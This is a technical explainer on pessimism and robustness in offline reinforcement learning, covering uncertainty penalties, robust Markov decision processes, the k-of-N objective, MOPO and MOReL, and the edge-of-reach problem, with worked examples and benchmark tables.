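### What clipping at zero changes

Chen and colleagues present a newer version of VI-LCB that replaces every negative Q-value with 0:

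Q(s,a) = max{ r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − b(s,a), 0 }

This is sound when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as their theory assumes, because no true value can then be negative.

Clipping has the same effect on the calculation as adding a penalty-free exit to every square. Penalties for wandering can no longer add up, so the agent no longer benefits from ending the episode just to avoid them. But clipping still doesn't make the agent prefer the route to the goal from the start. In the six-move example with c = 0.5 and 50 records per move, the last three moves have clipped values of about 0.15, 0.34 and 0.52, while the first three have a value of 0. An agent near the goal will go there, but at the start the route is tied with every other action worth 0, and the algorithm may pick any of them.

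With a reward of −1 for holes, clipping values at 0 would be a mistake, because stepping into a hole would get the same value as staying on the ice. A floor of −1, the lowest possible return on FrozenLake, is valid but doesn't fully solve the problem. If the penalties are large, the values of wandering on the ice and falling into a hole are both clipped to −1, so the planner ranks them equally.

The original algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues has a more useful fallback. It starts with all values at 0 and the most frequently recorded action in each state, and it changes a state's value and action only when an update raises the value. If the penalties outweigh every reward, the agent keeps copying the most common action in each state, which is sensible if the data come from a competent doctor but of little use if they come from a random walker.

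### Choosing the weight

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) studied a pessimism weight α that runs from 0, for no penalty, to 1, for a penalty covering the full estimated uncertainty. In the paper's grid-world experiments, an algorithm that penalised uncertainty outperformed both plain imitation of the data and planning without a penalty. The unpenalised planner did badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, which leaves many actions unrecorded.

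They expect the best α to lie somewhere between the extremes in general. Their bound on the loss can't locate it, however. For any candidate policy, the bound adds

(1 + α) × that policy's uncertainty + (1 − α) × the largest uncertainty of any policy

to the policy's shortfall from the best one. Raising α never increases this sum, since no policy is more uncertain than the most uncertain one. The bound therefore always favours full pessimism, even where a milder penalty would earn more in practice.

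Zighem and Vie tried several weights on FrozenLake and kept the best. Buckman and colleagues point out that choosing a weight this way requires running each policy in the real environment, which offline learning rules out.

A more accurate penalty reduces the problem without any such trials. Chen and colleagues recommend one that depends on how much the value varies among the possible next states. If they are all worth about the same, an error in their probabilities hardly matters, and the penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. With this penalty, and if every update uses the whole dataset, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/(1−γ)³. In the original analysis it grew with 1/(1−γ)⁵, which is 10,000 times larger at γ = 0.99. But a goal move with only two records would still carry a penalty far larger than a reward of 1.

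## Planning against the worst transition at every step

On FrozenLake, the algorithm subtracted a penalty from the reward for each move and used its estimated model of the ice unchanged. Worst-case planning keeps the original rewards but makes the model more pessimistic.

### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition models in place of the single best estimate, known as the nominal model. The goal is to

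maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

where J is again the expected return. Most planning methods assume that the set has one of two structures:

- An (s,a)-rectangular set lists the possible next-state probabilities separately for each state and action, and allows every combination of them.
- An s-rectangular set does this separately for each state, but can link the effects of different actions in the same state.

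For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of E[V(s′)] }

where 𝒫(s,a) contains the possible next-state probabilities for that state and action. For an s-rectangular set, the agent first picks a probability for each action, and the minimum then applies to all the actions in that state together.

An example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how much the structure matters. From a start state, one of two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with a reward of 0. Both states lead back to the start. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew which action led to the good state would get a discounted return of 4.74.

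If the agent doesn't know which of two actions leads to the bad state, an (s,a)-rectangular set has to include a model in which both do, because each of them might. The worst-case return is then 0 whatever the agent does. An s-rectangular set can keep the link between the actions, so that exactly one of them is bad. An agent that tosses a coin each time to choose between them then earns 2.37.

An agent with a memory could try an action once, then repeat it if it worked or switch if it didn't. If one action always works and the other never does, this strategy has a return of 4.29. But the standard theory for s-rectangular sets assumes that the set also contains every mixture of its members. In one such mixture, each action leads to the good state half the time at random. Nothing the agent observes there helps it choose, so exploring doesn't improve the worst-case return, which is 2.37 again.

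### Why rectangularity makes planning easy

In the robust Bellman equation, the minimum for each state and action is a small, separate optimization problem. The planner can solve these problems one by one, update the values and repeat. Each full update multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, as in ordinary planning.

Grand-Clément explains this with an imagined adversary who picks the transition probabilities. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the adversary can pick them independently in each state, just as a policy can pick its actions. Finding the worst model for a given policy is then an ordinary planning problem with the sign of the rewards reversed.

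Without rectangularity, a single unknown quantity may affect several states. A value that hurts the agent in one state may help it in another, so the planner has to compare whole models. For general uncertainty sets, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### A route with three uncertain steps

The independence that makes planning easy also lets the adversary choose the worst transition probabilities in every state at once. In an invented example, an agent can take a certain reward of 5 at the start or try a route that gives a reward of 10 after three successes in a row. A failure ends the attempt with no reward. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 in the nominal model, but 0.7 is also consistent with the data. Rewards are not discounted.

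The nominal value of the route is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so an ordinary planner chooses it over the guaranteed 5. Applying the robust Bellman equation backwards from the prize gives a value of 7 before the last step, 4.9 before the second and 3.43 before the first, so the robust planner takes the guaranteed 5 instead.

| Steps with the lower probability | Value of the route | Compared with a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|
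| 0 | 7.29 | 2.29 better |
| 1 | 5.67 | 0.67 better |
| 2 | 4.41 | 0.59 worse |
| 3 | 3.43 | 1.57 worse |

If the first and last models were the only possible ones, declining the route would have the higher expected return only if the last model had a probability above 59%.

This calculation is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty. The nominal value of the first step is 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.41, and the worst case subtracts 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98 from it. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version for sets that limit the distance from the nominal model separately for each state and action. For these sets, the worst-case return is the nominal return minus a penalty for every visit to a state and action. The penalty is the size of the set for that state and action multiplied by the spread in value among the possible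 next states.

Kumar and colleagues argue that rectangular sets include too many unlikely combinations of errors. If the error in each state is one coordinate, a rectangular set is a cube, and at its worst corner the error in every state is as harmful as possible. Limiting the total error gives a sphere inside the cube. The sphere fills 52% of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, so with many states nearly all of the cube lies outside the sphere.

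On the three-step route, a sphere that still lets any single step's success probability fall to 0.7 has its worst case at about 0.785 for every step. This makes the route worth 4.83, far more than 3.43 but still slightly less than the sure 5. A region's volume also doesn't determine how likely it is to contain the true model. The corners are unlikely if the errors are independent, but if ice lowers all three probabilities together, the true model may well be in the corner.

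### Limiting how much can go wrong together

In "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a budgeted uncertainty set, in which at most k state-action pairs may depart from the nominal model. The agent takes the route when k = 1, where it is worth 5.67, but declines it when k = 2, where its value falls to 4.41.

Budgets make planning harder. If both the policy and the departures can respond to what has happened so far, the planner can solve the problem efficiently by working backwards and counting how many departures remain. Otherwise the problem can be very hard. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) proved that even with k = 2, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy that never randomises guarantees a return above zero.

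Randomising can greatly improve the worst-case result when a budget limits how many things can go wrong. In an example by Wu and colleagues, two actions each normally give a reward of 1, and at most one of these rewards can drop to 0. Any fixed choice has a worst case of 0, while a coin toss guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Wu and colleagues still studied policies without randomness, because a hospital may be unwilling to choose treatments by coin toss.

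Another approach is to model the shared causes. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) treats each set of next-state probabilities as a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, called factors. Only the factors are uncertain, and planning stays efficient if they vary independently. In the paper's numerical examples, the resulting policy outperformed an s-rectangular one both in the worst case and under the nominal model.

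A looser form of coupling can make the agent take the three-step route. Suppose a wind that lowers the first step's probability to 0.7 also raises the second's to 0.95, and the opposite wind does the reverse. The worst case is then 10 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 5.99, which is enough for the agent to take the route. If the shared cause is instead ice, which lowers all three probabilities to 0.7, the worst case is still 3.43. Modelling the connection between states makes the agent less cautious only if worse odds in one state tend to come with better odds in another.

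### Weighing the models by probability

The objectives so far need only a set of possible models, but others also use each model's probability. For the route, suppose each step has the lower success probability in 10% of the plausible models, independently of the other steps.

Under a percentile criterion, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value guaranteed in, say, 95% of the models. At most one step is bad in 97.2% of them, so the route guarantees 5.67 and the agent takes it. At 99%, the agent has to allow for two bad steps, and it rejects the route.

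Rectangular planning also gives a percentile guarantee. Grand-Clément shows that if the uncertainty set contains the true model with probability 95%, the robust policy earns at least its worst-case value with at least that probability. This guarantee is often loose, so the policy might earn much more at the same level of confidence.

A soft-robust objective averages over the models. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2018) motivates it with an agent that can either found a start-up, which may make a fortune or go bankrupt, or teach at a school for a low but safe income. A worst-case planner always chooses to teach, because the start-up could go bankrupt.

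The method of Derman and colleagues treats the uncertainty in different states as independent, so the average return equals the return in a single model with averaged probabilities. On the route, each step has an average probability of 0.88 and the value is 6.81. The agent would decline only if the chance of a bad step exceeded about 53%. Unlike the Bayesian agent in the bandit, this agent has no memory, so it cannot learn during an episode which model it is in.

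The k-of-N objective scores a policy by its average return in the k models where it does worst, out of N drawn at random. With k = N this is the plain average, and with k = 1 it approaches the worst case as N grows. On the route, with k = 1, the agent still accepts at N = 20, where the value is 5.11, but declines when N is 26 or more.

All these values change if bad outcomes at the three steps share a cause. The last column of the table shows the case where all three steps are bad in the same 10% of the models and none is bad in the rest.

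| Objective | Value if steps vary independently | Value if one cause affects all three |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-robust average | 6.81 (take) | 6.90 (take) |
| 1-of-20 | 5.11 (take) | 3.90 (decline) |
| 95% percentile | 5.67 (take) | 3.43 (decline) |
| Rectangular worst case | 3.43 (decline) | 3.43 (decline) |

Each step is as likely to be bad in one column as in the other, so a designer who knows only each step's uncertainty can't tell whether rectangular planning is too cautious here.

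### An agent that learns when to ask for help

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested the k-of-N objective on image recognition. Their agent trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Ten of its actions name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards, then showed the agent pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct.

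An agent that followed a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. The 1-of-20 agent asked on 29% of them when it planned for all the pictures together, and on 89% when it planned for each picture separately. The difference resembles the effect of rectangularity. One predicted reward function may be unfavourable for a boot and favourable for a shirt, so the effects partly cancel when the agent plans for all the pictures together. When it plans for the boot alone, it faces the reward functions that are worst for the boot.

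This caution had little downside on familiar images. All the agents labelled between 96% and 99% of new digits correctly, and the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on at most 2% of them. But the agent also needed enough data to learn that asking for help is safe because it gives a steady reward. In a version with noisy rewards and only 1% of the training images, the networks had not yet learned this, so a more pessimistic setting did not lead to more requests for help.

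The driving test uses a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch space, and loses twice its speed for driving over an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they later appeared on the road, the more robust agents drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. The non-robust agents almost always drove at full speed. None of the networks had data on collisions on the road, but some predicted that these would be bad too, and that was enough to influence an agent that plans for its worst few predictions.

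Mohammedalamen and colleagues did not define a reward for the new situation, so the test doesn't show whether slower driving was worth the lost distance. They also assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and that only the rewards are uncertain. Their method stores a separate entry for each state, which limits it to small problems.

### What robustness costs and gains

Robust training of neural networks usually replaces exact worst-case planning with an approximate adversary. RAMBO, for example, trains the world model as the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) limits the adversary by keeping each step's next-state probabilities within a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence ε of the nominal ones. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

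On the three-step route, ε = 0.154 allows the success probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.7. With ε = 0.01 it can fall only to about 0.855, so the route's worst-case value is 6.25. With ε = 0.0025 it can fall only to about 0.878, and the worst-case value is 6.77. Cutting ε to a quarter halves the loss from the nominal value, from 1.04 to 0.52. This matches the paper's general result that the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case values grows at most in proportion to √ε. The agent gives up the route once ε is above about 0.05.

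The ordinary policy's gap is also the most value that a robust policy can give up if the nominal model turns out to be right. Under that model, the robust policy earns at least its own worst-case value, which is no lower than the ordinary policy's worst-case value. On the original route, the gap is 7.29 − 3.43 = 3.86, and choosing the sure 5 gives up 7.29 − 5 = 2.29.

Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, adds two such limited adversaries to PPO. One shifts probability towards next states with low values. The other draws more often on simulators whose physical settings cause the current policy to perform badly. A cruder method would sample several next states and plan for the one with the lowest value. With ten equally likely samples, that requires a divergence of 2.3, about 15 times what is needed to lower a probability from 0.9 to 0.7.

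RAPO was tested on a simulated quadrotor drone that has to move a cable-suspended payload along a set path. The familiar conditions had payloads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. In the shifted conditions, the payload weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long, and the range of random forces doubled. The comparison included domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics at random; EPOpt, which trains for the worst-performing simulators; and RARL, which trains against an adversary that applies forces.

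| Method | Error in familiar conditions | Error in shifted conditions | Crashes in shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

In familiar conditions, EPOpt's error was 21% higher than PPO's, RARL's was 12% higher, and RAPO's was only about 1% higher. Under the shift, RAPO's error was roughly half of PPO's. The errors leave out flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they should. The crash rates are rough because the paper bases them on 20 episodes, and rates of 12% and 16% don't correspond to a whole number of crashes out of 20.

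The results on a simulated walking robot were similar. Kim and Sreenath scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength, one at a time, to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value. RAPO's returns stayed close to PPO's between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, RAPO's returns stayed high while PPO's collapsed. EPOpt was conservative and RARL was unstable. RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO, but these tests suggest that much of the performance that robust methods usually give up is lost because of how they choose their bad cases.

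In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and froze the policies before testing. Scores run from about 0 for a weak reference policy to 100 for a strong one. For the walking robots, the four difficulty levels changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% to 40%.

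Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest shifts but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe, and both kinds got worse as the shifts grew. Part of the advantage came from stronger underlying algorithms. The two groups of online methods scored 5.5 and 6.6 points higher than the same algorithms without the robust addition. Some of the online methods trained for about 5 million steps while standard PPO trained for 2 million, so longer training may explain part of their gain.

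Offline methods gained less. The three groups changed by +3.8, −0.1 and +2.5 points, and each of the first two figures comes from a single method. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that the datasets may not cover the tested shifts, or that the conservative updates of offline methods may limit their robustness. The second explanation would mean that pessimism about missing data can hinder adaptation to changed conditions, but the benchmark does not test the two explanations separately. The scores also cover only altered conditions, so they do not measure how much robustness reduces performance when conditions stay the same.

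A method can also apply pessimism to a safety cost instead of the reward. In the same benchmark, a robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints. One method, SPiDR, raised the estimated safety cost where simulators disagreed about the next state. It scored 99.6% on opening the drawer and kept 84% of episodes within the limit on joint strain. Domain randomisation alone opened the drawer just as reliably, but none of its episodes stayed within the limit.

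### The case for planning for the worst

Several things often go wrong together. Chen, Hu and colleagues combined changes in friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, noise and delays on a hopping robot, using ranges from an existing humanoid system. They built a similar combination for a robot arm that pushes an object. The strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores, and the combined changes lowered scores more than any single change did. A budget that allowed only one departure from the nominal model would have excluded these conditions.

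The chance that a system's weak points would all fail by accident is irrelevant when someone is attacking it, because an attacker looks for those weak points. In the benchmark, a method trained against an adversary who altered its observations came first under both observation and action shifts. However, training for one kind of shift did not always produce the best results on that kind.

Worst-case planning also needs no probabilities, which are easy to get wrong. For example, an agent that assumes the steps are independent values the three-step route at 5.67 by the 95% criterion, but the correct value is 3.43 if the steps share a cause. The worst-case guarantee holds as long as the true model is in the set. That guarantee may be worth more than a higher average when a failure is permanent. A humanoid robot with a recovery policy that gets it back on its feet needs the guarantee less.

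A designer still has to choose the size of the set, and the right size depends on where the uncertainty comes from. The rectangular planner would take the route if the worst-case probability of each step were above 0.794. If the set is wide only because data are scarce, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of records, about three and a half times as much data would be enough to reach that threshold. But if the agent will face conditions missing from its data, the set has to stay wide however many records it has. For example, more flights with a light payload reveal little about how a heavy one will swing.

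## Penalised world models for walking robots

Exact worst-case planning requires a table of all states, which a walking robot can't have because its joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values. Offline methods for these robots therefore often apply an uncertainty penalty inside a learned model of the dynamics. The robot may fall or crash into things if the penalty weight is too small, and it may stand still if the weight is too large.

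### MOPO, step by step

*MOPO* set the pattern for these methods in 2020. It has four steps, and the last three repeat throughout training:

1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on the dataset to predict the next state and the reward. Each network predicts a variance as well as a mean.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy act inside the learned model for k steps, typically between 1 and 5.
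3. Replace each imagined reward r with r − λU(s,a), where U comes from the variances that the networks predict.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using a mixture of imagined and recorded steps.

The penalty rests on an exact formula for how far the model misjudges a policy:

return in the model − true return = γ · E[ G(s₀,a₀) + γG(s₁,a₁) + γ²G(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The expectation is over rollouts in the model. G(s,a) is the error in the expected value of the next state. It equals the policy's true value averaged over the next states the model predicts, minus its average over the next states that actually occur.

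Nobody can compute G without knowing the true values. But if no reward is larger than r_max, no value can be larger than r_max/(1−γ), so G is at most r_max/(1−γ) times the model's error in the next-state probabilities. Suppose U is never smaller than that error. Then the weight

λ = γ · r_max / (1 − γ)

guarantees that a policy's penalised return in the model is no higher than its true return, and the agent maximises a lower bound on what it will really earn.

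For γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, this weight is 99. An error of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 0.99, nearly the largest reward possible in one step. The weight is this large because the formula allows for every modelling error leading to the worst possible future. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), which summarises the referees' opinions, mentions that the bound is loose, although all the referees liked the paper. In practice, *MOPO* also uses a heuristic for U, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds, and users of such methods choose λ by trial and error.

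### MOReL ends the episode instead

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, penalises uncertain steps more harshly. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, in which each model in the ensemble predicts the next state and the algorithm takes the largest distance between any two predictions. If this distance is above a threshold, the agent goes to an absorbing state called HALT, which has a negative reward and which the agent cannot leave. Otherwise, there is no penalty.

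In an invented example, a robot earns 1 per step with its recorded gait, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. One unfamiliar step, which also pays 1, would let it switch to a gait that earns 1.5 per step, for a total of 150. With a MOPO-style penalty, the robot switches as long as the penalty on that step is below 49.5. With MOReL, it never switches if the models disagree too much about that step, however good the new gait is. *MOPO* identifies a potential benefit of its softer penalty, which is that the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

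The benefit is much smaller if the new gait itself is missing from the data. Walking repeats the same movements, so a small penalty on an unfamiliar stride is applied hundreds of times, and 0.5 per step is enough to rule the gait out.

Ni and colleagues point out an advantage of MOReL's harshness. Nothing follows a halt, so MOReL never has to rely on a Q-value in a region that the data barely cover. They say this is why it can use rollouts of up to 500 steps. MOPO, by contrast, still adds an estimate of future value after an uncertain step.

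The reward in the absorbing state matters too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a gentler variant that sets this reward to 0. This discourages a robot from entering the state if it would otherwise earn positive rewards. If most rewards in a task are negative, entering the state becomes attractive because the negative rewards stop, much like falling into a hole in FrozenLake.

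The method that produced MOReL's scores may also differ from the one its paper describes. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found no HALT state in MOReL's code, and the halt penalty there appeared significantly different from the published one.

### What happens to the scores as λ grows

Ni and colleagues' method for simulated robots normally has no penalty, like their agent in the bandit experiment. To see what a penalty would do, they subtracted

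λ · U(s,a) / (average U over the dataset)

from each imagined reward. At λ = 1, a step with average uncertainty therefore costs 1. Scores are on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert one.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
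| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The two locomotion benchmarks use the same three simulated robots: a hopper with one leg, a walker with two, and a running "half-cheetah". The NeoRL data come from more predictable policies and cover fewer actions. In Adroit, a robotic hand manipulates objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot navigates a maze. The last two rows leave out tasks where the method scored zero or near zero even without a penalty.

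The comparison favours λ = 0 somewhat, because Ni and colleagues kept all other settings at the values that worked best without a penalty. The drop at λ = 5 is still large, and it is worst where the recorded behaviour is poor, since an agent gains little by staying close to bad data. Scores fell by more than 10 points on six of the eight low-quality datasets in the sweep. On data from randomly acting robots, the score fell from 37.0 to 1.2 for the half-cheetah and from 34.1 to 0 for the walker. On the three D4RL datasets that include expert behaviour, the same penalty lowered scores of more than 100 by between 5 and 13 points.

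The D4RL row is nearly flat at first, although scores on individual datasets changed considerably in both directions. At λ = 0.2, the hopper-medium score rose from 54.2 to 105.8, while the average of the other eleven datasets fell from 82.5 to 78.1. The hopper-random score rose from 24.5 to 48.2 at λ = 0.04. That gain is less certain, because the six unpenalised training runs behind the 24.5 had a standard deviation of 28.5, compared with 7.2 for hopper-medium.

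AntMaze is the most sensitive to the penalty, possibly for the same reason as in the grid world. The robot gets no reward until it reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is 200 steps away and gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the robot could wait at the start with almost no uncertainty. The discounted reward is then about 0.135 at the start, and a penalty of 0.0016 per step cancels it. At λ = 0.04, the penalty for a step with average uncertainty is 25 times that. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score recovers slightly at λ = 5, where the penalty should discourage the robot even more.

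### Robots that stand still

A score measures lost return but does not show which actions the agent gave up. A hopper that falls on its first jump and a hopper that never jumps may both score close to zero. The robot's position can also mislead. When Ni and colleagues plotted the paths of their unpenalised agent in the larger mazes, many ended near the start or against a nearby wall. On their own, these paths could easily be mistaken for excessive caution, but they attribute them to the lack of any reward signal and the difficulty of modelling such long routes.

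*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) provides better evidence because it describes how two robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1, moved under different penalties. Its world model, RWM-U, predicts the next observation from the last 32, then uses that prediction as input for the following step. Five separate output networks make each prediction, and U is the variance between their means. U is meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty. In a test on ANYmal D, U rose along with the model's actual error during the rollout.

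The policy trained on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, with PPO as the learning algorithm. The robot's task was to follow commands to move at a given speed. Li and colleagues found three kinds of behaviour:

- At λ = 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in imagination. Under the real dynamics the robot often collided with things or could not walk at all.
- At λ = 1, it walked stably.
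- At λ = 2 or more, it often stood in place or made small movements that got it nowhere.

At λ = 2 the robots stopped walking, a clear case of policy collapse. The useful range was also narrow, since the weight that led to standing still was only four times the one that led to crashes. (These weights are not comparable with those of Ni and colleagues, who divide U by its average.) But the evidence is qualitative, as Li and colleagues give learning curves, pictures and videos, but no measured stride lengths or counts of how often each behaviour occurred.

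The reward function helps explain why standing still was the fallback. It gives the robot up to 1 per step for matching the commanded speed and up to 0.5 for matching the commanded turning rate. A robot that stands still when told to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s receives almost nothing for speed but the full 0.5 for not turning. It also avoids most of the deductions for joint torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of action. Before those deductions, walking yields roughly 1 more per step than standing still, and an uncertainty penalty larger than this difference is enough to make standing still the better choice.

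A well-chosen penalty helped. Without one, the same training led to collisions and falls in both walking tasks, though leaving it out did less harm when a robot arm had to reach for a target and the data covered the task well. A policy trained with the penalty could still improve on the behaviour in its data. On ANYmal D, a policy trained on a million simulated steps scored 0.82, against 0.79 for the policy that had collected the data.

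Li and colleagues then replaced part of the simulated data with recordings from the real robot, keeping the total at a million steps.

| Share of real data | Score on ANYmal D |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.59 |

The best mixture of real and simulated data beat the 0.88 scored by a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator. Too much real data lowered the score and made failures more common. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained few risky movements, so the model had few examples from which to predict falls. Simulated falls are easy to generate, and they reduce the model's uncertainty about some movements. Lowering the penalty weight leaves that uncertainty unchanged and only makes the agent less cautious about it.

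### Why removing the penalty is no cure

If the penalty exists to guard against model errors, a perfect model should make it unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. With no model uncertainty, the penalty was zero, so methods that differ only in how they penalise that uncertainty became the same algorithm.

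The table compares the results with those of MOBILE, a strong penalised method that uses a learned model. Each score is an average over three D4RL datasets. The last column gives the scores for RAVL, the fix that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | True dynamics, zero penalty | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 103.3 |
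| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 97.0 |

On one hopper dataset, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 when the model became perfect.

Short rollouts are the cause. In a simple example, a robot moves along a line of numbered squares, at most one square per step. The dataset covers squares 0 to 10, and every rollout starts on one of these squares and lasts three steps. The robot can reach square 13 on the third step but never earlier, whatever its policy. It therefore never acts from square 13, and the algorithm never updates the value of that square. But the algorithm uses this value to update the value of square 12. If the Q-network happens to output 1,000 for square 13, the estimated value of square 12 becomes about 990, that of square 11 about 980, and so on back to the start. Sims and colleagues call states like square 13 "edge-of-reach".

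They checked this explanation in a small two-dimensional world, using the true dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent's value estimates grew without limit, and it ended up heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. When they supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

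The size of the rewards on the D4RL robots points to the same cause. The model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. False rewards would have had to be around 10⁸ to produce the exploding Q-values.

Uncertainty penalties seem to have masked this problem by accident. Models tend to be less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties rose along with their own measure of unreliable values. A designer who lowers λ to make a robot less cautious may therefore cause it to seek states whose values are overestimated.

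They believe that this is the main problem on D4RL, where learned models are very accurate, but accept that model errors may matter more elsewhere. Li and colleagues' robots are probably such a case. At low λ, they earned high rewards in imagination but failed in reality, as happens when a policy exploits model errors. A penalty can therefore address both problems at once, and how much it addresses each depends on the robot, the model and the length of the rollouts.

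RAVL removes the penalty on model uncertainty but keeps pessimism about values. It trains several Q-functions and uses their lowest estimate as the value of the next state. The estimates differ most at the edge of what rollouts can reach, in states whose values training never updates, so the pessimism applies mainly there. The policy can still depart from the recorded behaviour, as long as its rollouts can reach the resulting states early enough to learn from them. With a learned model, RAVL roughly matched the best penalised methods.

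### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

Ni and colleagues remove both kinds of pessimism and make the rollouts longer. After H imagined steps, the estimated value of an action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H · Q(final state)

where Q is the network's guess about everything after the rollout. That guess is the part most prone to overestimation, and its weight shrinks as H grows. The table shows the weight for γ = 0.99, and the average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets when Ni and colleagues fixed the length of the rollouts.

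| Rollout length | Weight of the final guess | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.97 | 14.8 |
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 24.8 |
| 256 steps | 0.08 | 70.6 |
| Adaptive | varies | 80.1 |

Short rollouts harmed the half-cheetah least, as in Sims and colleagues' experiment. When the data included expert behaviour, it still scored 71.2 with three-step rollouts, while the hopper scored 1.7 and the walker 2.2.

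In long rollouts, model errors build up from step to step, which is the problem that short rollouts were meant to avoid. Ni and colleagues limit this in two ways. They normalise the signals inside the network to bound how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without this, prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests. They also stop a rollout when the ensemble's predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. MOReL stops rollouts for a similar reason but then assigns a bad outcome, while Ni and colleagues keep the estimated value of the state where the rollout stopped. In most tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, three quarters of the rollouts ended within a task-specific limit of 64 to 512 steps.

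The method also needs a large ensemble. With 5 models instead of 100, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 65.9.

The unpenalised agent is still not the best choice everywhere. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. The strongest penalised or otherwise conservative methods had higher averages on all four benchmarks, for example 83.6 on D4RL locomotion and 73.3 on NeoRL. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

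Penalties and long rollouts can also work together. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that combines a penalty with rollouts as long as a whole episode. The longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when the penalty was weak.

### Choosing λ without the real robot

Benchmark studies usually tune their settings by running the trained policies in the true environment and reporting the best result. Ni and colleagues did this for two settings other than λ, and the methods they compared with were also tuned this way. Offline learning does not allow such trials, and on a real robot each trial of a low λ would also risk the kind of collision the penalty is meant to prevent.

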